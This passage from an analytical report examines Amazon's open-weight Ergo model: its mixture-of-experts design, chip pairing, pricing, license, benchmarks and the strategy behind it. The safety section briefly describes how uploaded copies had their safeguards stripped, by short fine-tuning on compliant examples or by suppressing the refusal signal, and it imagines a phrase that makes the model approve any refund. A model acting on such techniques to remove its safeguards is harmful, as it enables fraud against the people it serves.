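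Amazon could afford to try to build a frontier model. If the whole effort cost $5 billion a year, which is another assumption, it would take up 2.3% of the $220 billion. But Amazon was short of chips, which customers were waiting for, and of people who could use them to make a competitive model.

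## The release of Ergo in December 2026

The AGI organization was mostly out of the news between August and November 2026. AWS shut down Premier, Canvas and Reel in September, and Amazon's autumn layoffs fell mainly on its retail business. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo at re:Invent, a model for writing software and for other long tasks that require tools.

According to *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026), Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, said that Ergo was the first model from a new "production line" that Amazon had begun building about 11 months earlier. That puts the start around January 2026, just after Jassy gave Pieter Abbeel charge of the base models, so the July layoffs came about six months into the project.

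Amazon may also be dropping the name "AGI". Abbeel's Frontier Model Research (FMR) team signed the announcement of Ergo, whereas the Nova 2 report lists "Amazon Artificial General Intelligence" as its author. Millward gives Peter DeSantis's title as senior vice president for foundational AI models, custom silicon and quantum computing. But *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) still describes him as the head of the AGI unit, so the change may be only in how Amazon presents itself.

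### How Ergo works

Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only about 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. Ergo is a mixture of experts, a design in which much of each layer is split into separate blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses which of them will process each token.

Ergo has 256 such experts, according to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026), an entry in a software directory. Eight of them work on any one token, together with a shared expert that works on every token. In a typical router, each expert gets a score for the token. The router picks the eight highest and turns their scores into shares that add up to 1. The output of the layer is then

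y = E₀(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₀ is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and g₁ to g₈ are their shares. The word "expert" is a little misleading, since the blocks seldom correspond to subjects such as law or cooking.

Eight of 256 experts is about 3%, less than the 5% of weights that Ergo uses. The rest of the 5% are weights that Ergo uses for every token, such as those in the shared expert and the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. If the 256 experts are all the same size, these common weights total about 21 billion and the eight chosen experts have about 34 billion.

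The design lets Ergo run with little computation for its size because it uses only a fraction of the model's weights for each token. A chip performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses, so Ergo needs about 110 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would need 2.2 trillion, 20 times as many.

It also makes Ergo fast. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch the weights they need from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In the most compact version Amazon distributes, Ergo's weights take up 626 gigabytes, of which the 55 billion active ones take up about 31. To write 400 tokens a second for one customer, the chips have to move about 12.5 terabytes of weights a second, compared with about 250 for a dense model of the same size.

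This second saving shrinks when AWS serves many customers at once, because their tokens need different experts. Together, 64 tokens with randomly selected experts would need about 87% of the experts. The chips would then fetch nearly the whole model, though they could use each expert for several customers before fetching the next. The saving in arithmetic would stay the same.

A mixture of experts saves no storage, since the router may select any expert at any moment. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article from a German AI site, reports that even the compact version needs at least four Nvidia GB300 processors or eight B200s. The French trade magazine LeMagIT, in its own *Amazon Ergo* (2026), also expected companies to struggle to run it on their own premises.

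Owning such a server would make little sense for the retailer with the refund requests. A million simple refund conversations a month would cost $4,500 on Bedrock. If the server cost $400,000, it would take more than seven years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. To justify buying one, a company would need far more traffic, or data that it can't send to anyone else.

Ergo accepts about a million tokens of input, roughly the same as Nova Premier, and can produce up to 128,000 tokens of output. It handles only text, so the customer with the cracked kettle would have to describe the crack in words, or the retailer would need a second model to process a photo of it.

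### The link with Amazon's chips

Amazon designed Ergo together with a new system called Trainium3SR, which pairs its existing Trainium3 chip with a second chip. Trainium3 processes the prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic because the model can process all the tokens at the same time. The second chip generates the answer, which mostly takes fast access to memory because the model has to produce one token after another. This chip has a large amount of very fast memory built in.

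Ergo writes more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of comparable models. A version called Ergo Turbo reaches up to 2,200 with the new system. At that speed, a 500-token refund reply would take about a quarter of a second instead of a second and a quarter, which few customers would notice. But a coding agent that writes 100,000 tokens would finish writing in 45 seconds instead of more than four minutes. Wood argued that speed can also improve results, because an agent that works in loops can test and correct more in the same time.

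Turbo was only in limited preview at launch, and Amazon had not set its price. DeSantis said in his keynote that Amazon would add capacity in the new year.

These speeds are the first concrete evidence for Jassy and DeSantis's argument for putting models and chips under one executive, but the evidence is partial. Amazon post-trained Ergo on a mix of Trainium and other chips, according to *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). DeSantis also promised to adapt other companies' models to the new system. If Claude can run just as fast on it, Amazon did not need its own model to sell the chip, although having one may have helped its engineers design the chip.

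Customers may have more trouble running Ergo on other hardware. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot in *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easy this would be at first, because Amazon had optimized the model for its own chips. KIberblick reported that Ergo worked with SGLang, a popular program for serving models, but only with a preliminary version of vLLM, another such program.

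### Price and license

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. For the refund conversation, that is about half the cost of Nova 2 Pro and about twice the cost of Nova 2 Lite. A shop with simple requests has no obvious reason to switch from Lite.

The price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed, matters more for agents. It is $0.03 per million tokens. Suppose an agent repairs a program in 50 steps, and its software resends the whole history of the work at each step, averaging 60,000 tokens. That adds up to 3 million input tokens, which cost $3 at the ordinary price. If 95% of them are cached, the cost falls to about $0.24.

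The weights are free, but the license is Amazon's own and does not meet the usual definition of open source. According to KIberblick's summary of the terms, anyone may adapt Ergo, build it into a commercial product and sell the result, as long as they include a copy of the license. But a company that rents out access to Ergo needs a separate contract with Amazon once its revenue reaches $20 million in 12 months. That threshold counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to Ergo.

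The retailer can therefore use Ergo in its customer service no matter how large the company grows. Google and Microsoft can't offer it on their clouds without Amazon's agreement. The rule protects the business that Amazon hopes to gain from a free model, since most companies will have to rent hardware to run it.

In AWS's EU regions, Ergo is available only through global routing, which can send a request to a data center anywhere in the world. A company that must keep its data in the EU would have to run the model itself.

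### Amazon's own tests

Amazon compared Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks form FMR-Bench, which the FMR team built from real work in Amazon businesses ranging from retail to chip design. One of the three, AI SWE, measures the share of software tasks that a model completes on the first attempt. Ultra Long Horizon does the same for very long tasks, and Code Quality grades the code against a list of criteria. Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of Ergo's training.

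The table compares Ergo with the strongest open-weights rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and with the newest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first three rows show results from Amazon's own tests.

| Test, December 2026 | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (AI SWE) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
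| Very long tasks (Ultra Long Horizon) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Science tasks (Terminal-Bench Science 0.1) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Office automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 68.5 |

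Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's tests but on only one of the nine public ones, FrontierSWE v2. Amazon would presumably say that other developers' models may have seen the public problems in training, and it calls its held-out tasks the most objective measure. This is a fair point, but the held-out tasks come from Amazon, so Ergo may have learned from similar Amazon work even if none of the tasks were in its training data. The FMR team could also have used the tasks to choose between versions of the model, which would adapt Ergo to them without training on them.

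The 6.8-point lead over Kimi on AI SWE could be due to chance, depending on the number of tasks. The margin of error for the difference would be about 9.5 points with 200 tasks and about 4.2 points with 1,000.

Ergo scores higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but it is almost certainly not better at writing software. Opus leads by 17 to 45 points on the other coding tests. The best models all score in the seventies on DeepSWE, so the test no longer separates them well.

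The gap is widest on very long tasks, of which Fable 5.2 completed more than three times as many as Ergo. As with Nova Act, small differences in reliability at each step become large ones over a long task.

Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on all three of Amazon's tests. On AI SWE, GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.8. Ergo was also close to the newest closed models in office automation, where the scores come from an independent leaderboard. Its lowest rank among open models was sixth of eight, on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work in many occupations. KIberblick pointed out that Amazon's comparison leaves out DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer.

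### Cost and time per task

On AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Amazon calls this "50% faster" because Kimi took about 50% longer, which means Ergo took about a third less time.

Kimi also fails more often on this test, so the difference in cost is larger per completed task. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives $2.16 for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi. Ergo's advantage would shrink or disappear on the tests where Kimi is stronger.

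The comparison with Claude matters more for Amazon's bet on low prices, but Amazon gave the cost per task only for Ergo and Kimi. If Ergo costs less than half as much per task as Opus 5.5, a company could run it twice on each task and still save money. If the two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, slightly more often than one attempt by Opus.

But the real figure would be lower, because a model that fails a hard task once tends to fail it again. Someone or something also has to tell the good attempt from the bad one. Automatic tests can often do that for code, but not for a refund decision that depends on whether the customer is telling the truth. On very long tasks, Ergo would need about six independent attempts to match one by Fable, and checking them all would take considerable work.

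### Independent results and reactions

In the first days after its release, outside tests rated Ergo lower than Amazon's own tests did. Artificial Analysis gave it 38 points on its general index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47, a figure KIberblick took from The Register. DeSantis acknowledged in the same Register article that Ergo does not match the best closed models.

Ergo scored 1,108 points for agent tasks on another ranking, the Agent Arena Index. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that this was the best score of any US open-weights model, fourth among all open models and 32nd overall. Ergo led the next US model, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab, by only four points, and Inkling was better at general chat.

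Amazon said that customers had asked it for an open model from a US provider. Wood saw a gap in the market because many of the leading open models are Chinese, but the gap is narrower than he suggested. Fried lists Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection among the other US companies that offer open weights. Ergo is better at coding than the US models that Amazon tested, but a company that only wanted to avoid Chinese models could already choose a US model before December.

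Analysts mostly approved of Ergo but were not excited by it. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester told Fortune that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio, a company that sells AWS services, told Millward that the release confirmed where the market was going.

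It is too early to know what customers think. Four days after a release, few companies have finished a careful trial, and a partner that earns money from AWS projects is not neutral. KIberblick saw no compelling reason for companies that already run Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek themselves to switch, and advised its readers to compare the models on their own tasks.

### Safety and the release of the weights

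All 12 benchmarks in Amazon's comparison measure ability. None measures how often Ergo refuses to help with fraud or a cyberattack, or how easily a hostile message can trick it into sending money.

According to KIberblick, Amazon states in Ergo's license that it has not designed or tested the model for uses that EU law classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. For important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, the license requires human oversight, testing and a notice to the people using the product. It also forbids anyone to deliberately disable the model's safeguards.

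Someone had already broken that last rule by 2 December, when KIberblick found copies of Ergo on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed. Removing safeguards is usually much easier than building a model. A developer can briefly train an open model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or find and suppress the internal signal that leads it to refuse. Other people can then download the altered copy without knowing how to make one.

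If a criminal used a closed model such as Nova Premier to write fraudulent emails, Amazon could close the account, filter similar requests or replace the model for everyone at once. It can still do these things for Ergo on Bedrock, but not for copies on other people's machines, and it may not know who has one. Likewise, if researchers find next year that a certain phrase makes Ergo approve any refund, Amazon can fix its own version, but a retailer that runs a downloaded copy has to learn of the problem and replace it.

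The main reply is that Ergo adds little to what is already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also open and scores higher on most public tests, so a criminal who wants a capable model without safeguards does not need Amazon's. Ergo is also too large to run on ordinary computers, though anyone can rent a suitable server. Outside researchers can examine open weights and may find problems that Amazon missed.

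The reply is fairly strong for Ergo. It would be weaker for a later model from the same team if that model were the best one anybody could download. Amazon would then have to decide before the release whether the model was safe enough, because it could not undo the release.

### The July explanations after Ergo

Ergo counts heavily against the strong version of the retreat explanation, in which Amazon would stop building large models and sell only other companies' models. About four months after the cuts, the team Amazon had kept released a model with 1.1 trillion weights, and Wood spoke of "future models". A company that was giving up on large models could have completed a half-finished project, but it would have had little reason to announce successors.

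A weaker version of the argument is still plausible, which is that Amazon stopped competing to build the most capable model and chose the easier goal of competing on cheap, open models. Amazon did not release a model that rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and developers who expect to lead usually keep their best models closed so that they can charge more. The test scores and the price also fit this explanation well.

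In June, DeSantis said he wanted Amazon's models to be among the most capable on the market, according to *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员* (茄子, 2026). The announcement of Ergo describes it as "in the mix with the frontier", which is generous because it scored 15 to 20 points below GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own software test. DeSantis had not reached his goal by December, but he had about six months left. Such gaps can widen or narrow quickly. Anthropic's score on the very long tasks rose from 5.7 with Opus 4.8 to 60.1 with Opus 5.5.

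Of the explanations for the layoffs, concentration of resources best fits the release of Ergo. Business Insider's sources had said in July that Amazon was putting its resources into one flagship model, that FMR was building it, and that it would probably appear at re:Invent. They were right on all three points, which makes the rest of their account more credible. As this explanation predicted, Ergo leaves out images, video and speech, and it is strongest in coding, where Nova 2 Pro had been weakest.

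Ergo appears to be much better at coding than Nova 2 Pro, though Amazon did not test the two side by side. In December 2025, Nova 2 Pro scored about 15 points below GPT-5.1 on repairing real software. A year later, Ergo beat GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, by 10 points on AI SWE and by 33 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test.

None of this proves the layoffs helped. Amazon had been building its production line since about January, so much of the costly pre-training may have been over by July. If so, the chips freed by the cuts would have been most useful for post-training. That is plausible, but Amazon had also laid off post-training staff, and it has not published how many people or chips it moved to Abbeel's team. Ergo might have been as good or better if the laid-off employees had stayed.

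Ergo's release is less conclusive about whether Amazon was shifting from building models to deploying them. Ergo suits a deployment strategy well, since AWS's embedded engineers could install it at a customer's company, adapt it to the customer's data and connect it to Kiro, AWS's tool for writing software. They could do much the same with Claude, which AWS still sells, but they could not give the customer its weights.

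But if Amazon had cut model builders because the available models were good enough, it would have had little reason to spend the rest of the year finishing a new one. The deployment explanation would need evidence that people from the AGI organization moved into customer work, and the release of Ergo provides none.
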